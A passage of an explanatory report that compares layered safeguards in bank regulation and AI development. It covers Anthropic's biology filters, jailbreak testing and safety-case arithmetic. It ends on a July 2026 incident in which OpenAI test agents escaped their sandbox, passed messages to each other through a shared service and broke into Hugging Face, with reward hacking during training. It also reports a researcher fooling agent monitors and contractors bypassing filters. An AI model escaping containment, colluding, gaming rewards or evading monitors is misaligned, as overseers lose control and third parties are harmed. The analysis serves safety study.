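In its *Report of the Analytical Task Force on the overlap between capital buffers* (2021), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, set out which rules permit the overlap. Equity in a bank's main buffers may also count towards the leverage ratio and towards resolution requirements based on total exposures, but not towards the minimum capital requirement or resolution requirements based on risk-weighted assets. The invented bank's problem therefore arises under real EU law, but only because its resolution requirement is based on total exposures. Double counting can also occur within the capital rules alone, because the leverage ratio is one of them.

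A bank that breaks the resolution rule does not necessarily have to close. The authorities must react, but they can choose among measures ranging from limiting the bank's dividends to assessing whether it is failing.

The task force used balance sheets from the end of 2019 for 95 European banking groups and projected them to 2024, when the final resolution requirements would apply. It estimated that banks could use 29% of their buffers without breaking another rule. Changing the main assumptions moved the result by no more than 3 percentage points. For more than half the banks, the overlap made the buffer largely or wholly unusable. Banks that calculated risk with their own models could use 27% on average, compared with 67% for banks that used the standard method. The banks' own models usually produce lower risk weights, which reduce the capital requirement and make the rules based on total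 exposures the tighter limit.

The ECB and ESRB's *Report of the ECB-ESRB workstream on buffer usability* (2026) gives higher figures for 83 euro-area banking groups at the end of 2024. The banks could use 45% of their buffers by roughly the 2021 method, and 55% by a second method that also considers the buffer above the resolution requirement. The 2021 figure of 29% was a projection for a different group of banks, so the difference between 29% and 45% does not show that usability rose. By both methods, the largest global banks, whose failure would do the most damage, could use only about a third of their buffers.

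The ECB and ESRB also point out that a bank with unusable buffers reaches the point of failure sooner, which gives the authorities less time to act. The double counting has this effect because it makes buffers unusable.

Banks do not always examine the overlap themselves. In a European Banking Authority survey of 53 banks, described by the ECB and ESRB, most set targets for several requirements but did not seem to take full account of how these interact. The ESRB has given regulators a simulation tool that calculates the overlap from a bank's balance sheet. The Japanese and American cases mostly lacked this kind of joint check.

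Economists disagree about why banks seldom use their buffers. One explanation is stigma, the fear that investors will take a falling buffer as a sign of trouble. Schmitz, Posch and Strobl (2023), economists at Austria's central bank, reject this explanation. In *The EU macroprudential review should prioritize removing regulatory overlaps*, they argue that regulators should deal with the overlaps first. Stigma and overlaps could both contribute, but regulators can measure and remove overlaps more easily than stigma.

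The ESRB task force took no position on whether to remove the overlaps and noted that regulators had intended them. Each rule backs up the others in case one measures risk badly. Banning double counting while leaving every requirement at its current level would force many banks to hold more equity or convertible debt. The benefit of a buffer that works may justify that expense, but somebody has to compare the two.

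### Credit Suisse: two rulebooks and a takeover

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been struggling for years when clients began withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in October 2022. According to the FSB, the bank had liquid assets of 230 billion francs, and it got through the month without help from the central bank.

A second run began in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and a large shareholder's public statement unsettled investors further. On the evening of 15 March, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, FINMA judged that the bank could not continue, because it was running out of liquidity.

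The capital figure may have overstated the bank's strength. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that FINMA had relaxed Credit Suisse's capital requirements in 2017, which hid the bank's true condition and delayed corrective action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024). The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) mainly blamed the bank's directors and executives, who had resisted repeated interventions by FINMA. It did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

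The authorities also had a resolution plan. FINMA had begun intensive crisis work in the summer of 2022 and had valued the bank twice for a bail-in. On 18 March it sent near-final documents to regulators abroad. The plan was to wipe out the shareholders, convert more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares, appoint new managers and reopen the bank on Monday 20 March. Its core equity would have been about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with the EU's legal minimum of 4.5% before buffers.

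Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the authorities announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. UBS gave Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered large new loans. By the end of March, Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs of liquidity support, according to finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). The bank repaid all of it, and UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it.

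### Whether the resolution plan would have worked

The Swiss authorities thought a takeover would immediately reassure clients and markets. They doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence and worried about how investors elsewhere would react to the losses. BusinessLive (2023) reported that finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was also unwilling to let Switzerland run the first experiment in closing a global bank.

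The FSB's review found no major obstacle that would have prevented the bail-in, so the FSB rejected critics' conclusion that the resolution rules did not work. The foreign regulators involved confirmed they were ready to support the bail-in, and FINMA said it would have gone ahead with it if the merger talks had failed. The FSB considered the plan an executable alternative to the solution the Swiss preferred.

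The FSB was partly judging its own work. It wrote the international standard, its members had based their planning on it for years, and an official of the EU's Single Resolution Board led the drafting of the review. But the review describes specific preparations, which are good evidence that the authorities could have carried out the legal steps.

They are weaker evidence that clients would have stayed. A bail-in supplies equity, but Credit Suisse met its equity requirement and was losing its clients' trust. The relevant probability was that resolution would fail *given a run of this kind*. Equity of 44%, new managers and a 100-billion-franc credit line might have stopped the run, but nobody had seen a bail-in on this scale. Exercises could test the procedures more easily than the result, as with BP's spill plan.

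The resolution plan also depended on an emergency decree for its credit line, because Switzerland had only a draft law for lending public money to a bank in resolution. The takeover needed emergency decrees too, including one that took away both banks' shareholders' right to vote on it, so the need for a decree doesn't show that the takeover was the better choice.

The plan was therefore probably workable as a procedure, but its effect on confidence remains unknown. The choice of a takeover shows only that the authorities thought it more likely to succeed. They had that option because Switzerland had a second global bank that could act as buyer. UBS is now the only one, so a plan for UBS can't rely on a Swiss buyer of similar size. The parliamentary inquiry, in extracts on niepelt.ch, also criticised Swiss emergency planning for focusing too much on Switzerland when the bank involved operates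 worldwide. But the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, noted in its reply that the inquiry agreed the takeover was preferable to the alternatives.

By contrast, US authorities resolved Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank that spring without bailing out shareholders or unsecured creditors, even though they had done little resolution planning for them. None of the three had the long-term debt that global banks must hold. At Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, however, the authorities used an exception to protect deposits above the insurance limit because they feared the run would spread. Having a detailed plan did not reliably predict whether officials would use resolution.

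International bodies kept prevention and response apart even in their reviews of the crisis. The FSB covered only resolution and left capital rules and supervision to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital standards. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (FSI, 2026) summarises the Basel Committee's separate report. Neither review covered whether capital that satisfies supervisors will also reassure frightened clients after a bail-in.

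### The written-off bonds

As part of the takeover, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16.5 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. Banks issue these bonds as a second layer of capital, on terms that allow the bank to cancel or convert them in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here the bondholders received nothing and the shareholders received 3 billion francs. In a resolution, both groups would have received nothing.

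About 3,000 investors challenged the order, and on 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled it unlawful (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which the court held had not occurred because Credit Suisse had enough capital and met its requirements. The state's support had provided liquidity without directly changing the bank's equity. The court also found that no statute gave FINMA the necessary power, and that the emergency provision written for the purpose was unconstitutional. The FSB had read the contracts differently in 2023, writing that public support triggered the write-off.

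If the ruling stands, a healthy capital ratio can prevent the authorities from cancelling a bank's AT1 bonds outside resolution, even when the bank is failing for lack of liquidity. A test meant to prevent failure would then block a measure for handling it when the authorities need that measure.

FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, and UBS also appealed. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a separate claim by bondholders for about $370 million. SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme* reports that the court found Switzerland immune from the suit because it had acted as a regulator. Some investors are also pursuing arbitration under investment treaties.

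### More capital behind foreign subsidiaries

The main Swiss reform under debate concerns the equity that UBS's Swiss parent company must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent owns a subsidiary worth 50 and holds 30 of equity against it. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, 20 of the loss falls on equity that supports the rest of the group. If the parent must hold 45, or 90% of the subsidiary's value, only 5 of the loss falls on that equity. The rule helps to prevent failure and gives the authorities more options after a failure, because the parent can sell a subsidiary at a poor price without ruining itself.

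The government proposed 100%. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90%, which UBS estimates would require about $16 billion in additional equity (Anews, *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS*, 2026). UBS objected that the measure does not address the causes of Credit Suisse's collapse. The bank has a point, since Credit Suisse met its capital requirements when it failed, though more equity at its Swiss parent company might have made subsidiaries easier to sell. A committee of the lower house also backed 90% in November (*Lex UBS*, 2026), and a final decision will come in 2027 at the earliest.

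UBS had supported an alternative that would let it use more AT1 bonds in place of equity. How far those bonds can replace equity depends partly on when the authorities may write them off, and the Federal Supreme Court has yet to decide that question.

### How an expected rescue changes prevention

The spending model in the first section assumes that the chance of failure depends only on prevention. In banking, it can also depend on the response people expect. If lenders expect the state to rescue a bank, they have less reason to charge it more for taking risks, and the bank then has less reason to avoid those risks. Economists call this moral hazard.

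Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its bondholders would lose half their money if it did. They need about 1% a year in extra interest to cover that risk, or 2% if the bank doubles its chance of failure to 4%. But if they believe that a rescue is 90% likely, they need only 0.1% at first and 0.2% after the risk doubles, so taking the additional risk costs the bank a tenth as much.

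This effect can cancel the benefit of a good response. If a rescue halves the harm from a failure but leads banks to double their chance of failing, expected harm stays the same.

Supporters of bail-in answer that resolution strengthens prevention, because bondholders who expect losses will watch the bank and charge for risk. This works only if bondholders believe the authorities will impose the losses, and the Credit Suisse case gave them mixed evidence. AT1 bondholders lost everything, but shareholders kept a little, and holders of the bail-in bonds escaped the conversion that FINMA had prepared.

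Officials deciding over a single weekend have a strong reason to avoid a bail-in. If it goes wrong, the damage is immediate and they will take the blame, while the benefit of greater discipline comes years later and mostly at other banks. Investors can foresee this and may doubt that officials will carry out even a well-prepared plan. The FSB acknowledged that resolving Credit Suisse successfully could have shown markets that the approach worked.

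The prospect of losses can also make failure harder to prevent in a crisis, if frightened creditors rush to withdraw. Resolution rules reduce this danger by counting only debt with at least a year left before repayment. However, most of the money that leaves in a run belongs to depositors and trading partners, who can withdraw it at once. Making bondholders bear losses may encourage a bank to take fewer risks in good years, but it does little to prevent such a run.

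Making managers lose money after a bank fails can also help prevent failures. Swiss law requires the government to restrict bonuses when a major bank receives state aid. After the rescue of Credit Suisse, the finance ministry cancelled outstanding bonuses for the executive board and cut them by 50% and 25% at the next two levels. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the cuts in September 2026. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports the court's reasoning that only postponing the bonuses would create "perverse incentives". The court described the law's purpose as preventive, according to finanzen.ch. But those affected lost a small sum, 68,000 francs on average, and kept cash pay averaging about 1.4 million for their last year.

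## AI developers' layered safeguards and how their combined strength is estimated

Bank regulators can measure prevention and response in the same unit, but AI developers have no obvious unit for combining safeguards as different as training, filters and account bans. Developers also tend to handle both prevention and response themselves, so a gap is more likely to open between two teams in one company than between two agencies.

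Anthropic has described in some detail how it tries to keep people from using its Claude models to make biological weapons. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The top event here is a user getting substantial help towards a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect in July, contains the company's main commitments. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It expects these protections to work but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

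The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, promised more than the current one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that under that version, Anthropic would have paused development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It also notes that such frameworks have shaped laws in California, New York and the EU. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argued that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Any safety estimate for a single company is limited for the same reason, since an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards.

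| Layer | How it works | Side of the top event |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests | Prevention |
| Input and output filters | Smaller AI systems check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Prevention |
| Account checks | Staff verify who users are before giving them access or exemptions | Prevention |
| Monitoring | Slower, more thorough systems search conversations for misuse | Response |
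| Repair of bypasses | Engineers retrain the filters or the model against a new trick | Response |
| Account bans | The company shuts out a user and may alert the police | Response |
| Protection of model weights | Security controls stop thieves from copying the model itself | Prevention |

Repairs and bans usually follow a user's success or a string of suspicious attempts, but they also help prevent the next success. The weights in the last row are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company.

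### The evidence for each layer

Refusal training is hard to judge on its own because outsiders who put dangerous questions to a public model also face its filters, so they measure the two together. Refusal rates can also mislead. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model may handle a first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth.

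More evidence exists about the filters. When a filter detects a restricted biology request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch the filters caught almost every biology question, because harmful and useful work can look alike. Vaccine researchers, for example, may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. That figure measures how much less the filters inconvenience honest users, not how strong the filters are, although Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests.

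Between April and September 2026, Anthropic tested its biological weapons filters through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find bypasses. It also built an automated system to attack them and ran it on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) reports that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and filter generation. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

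Automated attacks now let defenders find holes faster. They also make a filter's survival of months of human attack weaker evidence that it is secure, since the same filter might not survive two days of automated attack.

Account checks partly replace the filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a more permissive set of safeguards, so safety depends more on how well the company vets them. Bans also depend on account checks, because a ban delays a user by only ten minutes if they can open a new account in that time.

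Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the unnamed users sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, WDBO (2026) reported. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but they can't show how many it misses. Anthropic could estimate that by planting realistic test conversations and counting how many its monitors fail to flag.

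METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks, has tested a different set of Anthropic's monitors, the ones that watch AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This suggests that current models, whose reasoning is easier to watch than the researcher's, would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

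Anthropic's plans for repairing its safeguards date from 2024. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes retraining filters quickly against each new bypass and changing the model's instructions if a proper fix takes longer. The company worries most about what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company also published a draft scale for rating how severe a bypass is. A shared scale could help engineers decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure how long a fix takes.

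The 2024 plans for protecting weights included temporary access that several people must approve, fake weights as bait for intruders, and tests by outside security experts. Anthropic aims to stop most but not all attackers. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under pressure from a state, from the attackers its security standard requires it to protect against. It recommends that the whole industry use much stronger security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological weapons.

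Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Bounty hunters and the experts Anthropic consults on its filter rules have checked parts of the biology safeguards, but these checks do not test the safeguards as a whole.

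### A setting that switched off two layers

Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report that its filters had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired.

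A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. The filters and monitoring on these platforms, nominally two layers, therefore had a common cause of failure.

Even a small gap can greatly change a combined estimate. Suppose that filters miss 5% of dangerous requests and monitoring misses 20% of those, so both fail for 1% of dangerous requests. If another 1% of dangerous requests take a route where both layers are switched off, the overall failure rate roughly doubles to 2%. An attacker who knows about that route will use it every time, so the 1% estimate doesn't apply to that attacker.

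No serious harm seems to have followed, which makes this a near miss. Anthropic had a Claude model search all the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

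A second failure on these platforms shows why the starting point matters when measuring repair time. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work and without the biology filters. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks, which is the relevant figure for estimating the risk.

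The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Anthropic may look worse than them partly because it disclosed more.

### From separate layers to one argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. An inability case rests on evidence that the model is not capable of giving much help to someone misusing it. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which rests on the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had also introduced safety cases, along with a central system for halting its models' output.

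Anthropic says that Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker, so the company can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. Yet the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026) says that the company's August report treats biological weapons less formally than misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts harmfully.

The available worked control case, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical developer. It measures all the layers of safeguards in one unit, the attacker's time. The attackers it considers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A serious attempt takes a novice more than two weeks, and safeguards work by making it take longer.

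The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Hired testers then try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each tester has succeeded with after each hour of work. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as the one the model would give without safeguards.

Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. It sets the size of that penalty using results from a second group of testers, who try to get around the identity checks.

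The developer then converts time into risk:

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates the result with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one, changing only p(t) each time.

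For the protected assistant, the developer shifts the success curve to the right by the time spent on evasion. If *r* requests would take r/Q days at a rate of *Q* a day, and evading the safeguards for them takes another E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, there are 10 attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of damage, and 5% of the people who complete the work succeed. An attacker needs 100 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 50 days with an unprotected assistant. If safeguards add an extra day for each answer, it takes 150 days.

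| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 50 | 20% | 100 |
| Protected assistant | 150 | 2% | 10 |

The unprotected assistant adds 98 units of damage a year and the protected one adds 8. If the developer has decided in advance to accept no more than 10, it may release the protected assistant.

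The estimate so far covers a fixed set of safeguards, but somebody may later discover a universal bypass, which would push the risk back towards 98. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers keep working after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimate approaches the limit.

A simulation of a sudden and complete collapse of the safeguards tests whether a month is fast enough. With the example figures, risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers need time to finish their work, so a one-month response is adequate. The simulation joins prevention and response in one calculation, much as an engineer can compare the timing of a radioactive release with the progress of an evacuation. If attackers needed only a few days, the same safeguards and one-month response would fail the test.

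The developer's main arguments in the complete safety case are that novices following the studied route are the only serious danger, that the measured safeguards and promised response keep that danger below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

In the example, the evidence for the third part, that safeguards will stay in place, is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them. But at Anthropic, an internal setting removed safeguards for 11 months. A developer would therefore need to check regularly that the filters run on every route to the model, for instance by sending harmless test requests that the filters should block.

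The automated attacks also cast doubt on the assumption that paid testers are more competent than attackers. That was reasonable when both worked by hand, but a novice with a good automated system might now do better than a skilled tester without one. Attackers also adapt to layered safeguards, so a layer's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it would withstand someone trying to defeat all the layers.

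The simulation also assumes that a public bypass would not lead more people to try. It plausibly could, and expected damage rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that combining many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms. The formula is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the true figure, even to within a factor of ten.

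*D* also includes a large part of the response that no AI developer controls. The damage from a biological attack depends on how quickly doctors recognise it and what treatments they have. A developer could estimate its own part of the risk perfectly and still get the total wrong by a factor of ten if it misjudged the public health system.

### How fast a company must close a bypass

A simpler calculation shows how prevention and repair can substitute for each other. If safeguards work for 50 days on average before a bypass appears, and the company then takes 5 days to find and close it, protection is open for 5 days in every 55, or 9% of the time:

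share of time open = repair time ÷ (sound time + repair time)

Halving the repair time and doubling the interval between bypasses both bring the share down to 4.8%. A company that looked only at this figure would choose whichever was cheaper. But the two changes produce different patterns of openings:

| | At present | Repair time halved | Interval doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time open | 9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
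| Openings per year | 6.6 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Length of each opening | 5 days | 2.5 days | 5 days |

Someone who can do harm within six hours can use any opening. Doubling the interval halves this person's opportunities, while halving the repair time slightly increases their number. Against someone who needs four uninterrupted days, halving the repair time works much better because no opening then lasts long enough, whereas doubling the interval would still leave three or four chances a year. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach suits slow harms and leave fast ones as an open problem.

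Leaked information also weakens the case for repair. Closing a bypass stops new answers, but the user keeps the old ones. Someone who needs 20 days of access can get it through four 5-day openings and finish after 170 days. If the user then publishes the answers, other people can use them without getting past the safeguards.

Automated attacks could change these figures. If attackers could find a new bypass every two days and repair still took five, a bypass would be open 71% of the time. To get back to 9%, the company would have to find and close each bypass in about five hours. Anthropic's results suggest that a repair time that was adequate against human attackers may soon be too slow. They do not prove that outsiders can attack this fast, and the company can use its own system to find bypasses first.

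Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot repair the safeguards, because users can keep the original copy whatever the company releases later. They can run that copy without the company's filters, monitoring or bans, and retrain it to stop refusing. The repair time is effectively infinite, so a single lasting bypass defeats the safeguards permanently. Stolen weights pose the same problem, though fewer people may have them at first.

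Supporters of open-weight models can argue that these models also strengthen society's defences, for example by helping people find and fix software flaws. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, such benefits would lower *D* or the chance that an attack succeeds. That could justify a release, but the developer has to make the argument before releasing the model, since it cannot withdraw the model if the argument is wrong.

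### Alignment techniques that fail together

Safeguards against misuse assume the model does not itself try to cause harm. Alignment techniques are meant to ensure this, and developers often describe them as layers too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these layers would fail under the same conditions. If they would, adding more brings little extra protection, as with any common-cause failure.

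Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three to be vulnerable to the same five conditions. For instance, all three rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

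Debate and representation engineering complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that the only weakness the two clearly share is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

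The conclusion follows from the arithmetic of common-cause failures, but there is little evidence of how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. Dung and Mai mark each technique as vulnerable or not, without probabilities, so the same pair of marks can describe very different risks. For example, suppose a dangerous condition holds 10% of the time and two techniques each fail 10% of the time overall. If each fails 91% of the time under that condition and 1% otherwise, both fail together 8.3% of the time. If each fails 19% of the time under it and 9% otherwise, both fail together only 1.1% of the time, close to the 1% expected from independent techniques.

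Dung and Mai also chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques and left out weaknesses specific to one, so their comparison was likely to find a lot of overlap. The choice is sensible because general weaknesses matter most for joint failure, but it means the number of shared marks can't measure correlation. Some marks are also doubtful. In their table, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification, a technique in which a human breaks tasks down for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their text they describe it as possibly prone to both.

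The paper calls its analysis exploratory, and the analysis gives good support to the modest claim that a developer using all three of the easy techniques should not multiply their failure rates as if the techniques failed independently.

Dung and Mai's study also leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit harm when alignment fails. They consider these measures promising because they work differently. That is a reason to invest in response, but different methods can still share a weakness. In the biology case, refusal training, filters and monitoring all rely on what the user writes to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a good disguise might get past all three. An identity check uses other information, so it may add more protection than a fourth safeguard based on the same text.

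### When limited capability does most of the work

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. METR published a review of that part of the report in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

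METR had previously assessed an argument separately from its conclusion. Its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section, part of Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

Other evidence suggests that the safeguards were weaker than a list of them would imply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) pointed out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only during a later review. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

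Limited capability, if it counts as a layer, differs from the others because developers did not build it as a safeguard and are working to remove it. Inspectors can check the size of a small reactor, but a model's limits are hard to measure, and its successor will have fewer of them. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

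Other layers may also depend on limited capability. Monitoring, for example, works better when a model cannot hide its plans, as METR's test inside Anthropic suggested. Suppose a model is too limited to carry out 99% of its harmful plans and monitoring stops 90% of the rest, so that one plan in 1,000 succeeds. If a more capable model can carry out half of its plans and hide half of those from the monitors, one in four succeeds. The risk has grown 250-fold, although the company has not removed any safeguard. An analyst who treated the two layers as independent and updated only the first would have expected a 50-fold increase.

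A developer that counts a model's limited capability both as a layer of protection and as the reason its monitors work is relying on the same protection twice, like a bank whose equity counts towards two rules at once. Developers could deal with this by giving two estimates, one for the current model and one that assumes limited capability no longer provides any protection. The second estimate would also show how much the safeguards they have built must improve before the next model arrives.

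The conclusion of METR's misalignment review does not carry over to biological weapons. Anthropic already accepts that its models could help attackers with existing kinds of biological weapon, so filters, account checks and repair have to provide most of the protection. For new kinds, the company still relies partly on its models falling short of a threshold. In May 2026 it changed that threshold from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, saying this would track the danger better. In August it reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give relevant attackers significant help, which means they might have met the old one.

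## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools. OpenAI was testing the models without most of the filters, account checks and bans that protect released models. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out about the break-in a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

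The top event was the agents' escape onto the internet from a test environment that OpenAI had built to keep them offline. The break-in came three days later, so anything that could have stopped it after the escape counts as response.

### What OpenAI was testing and what it had left off

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks presents a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

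OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. In a technical report published the same day, 26 August, OpenAI said it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

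| Safeguard | During the test | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Off | They would hide the model's full ability |
| Instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions | Not applied | It had not extended all its product safeguards to internal tests |
| Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning | Not running | It had used them mainly on internal coding work |
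| Isolation from the internet | On | |
| Security alerts on the network | On | |

The first explanation is a good one for filters, since a test of hacking ability is useless if a filter blocks the hacking, but it does not apply to monitors that only read an agent's reasoning and alert staff, which would leave the agent's score unchanged. Without the other safeguards, prevention depended on isolation and on how the models behaved.

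### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no direct internet access. However, all the sandboxes got their software from one internal service, and in May agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for each other. By 26 May some had also reached the internet.

The leak probably made the model's training worse. Training is meant to be a second layer behind isolation, so that a model stays within its task even if the sandbox has a hole. But this research model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that some of the training had rewarded cheating. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program received a high score for copying the original. Attempts to probe computer systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that contributed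 to the model.

OpenAI had three chances to see the danger before the break-in:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that they were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
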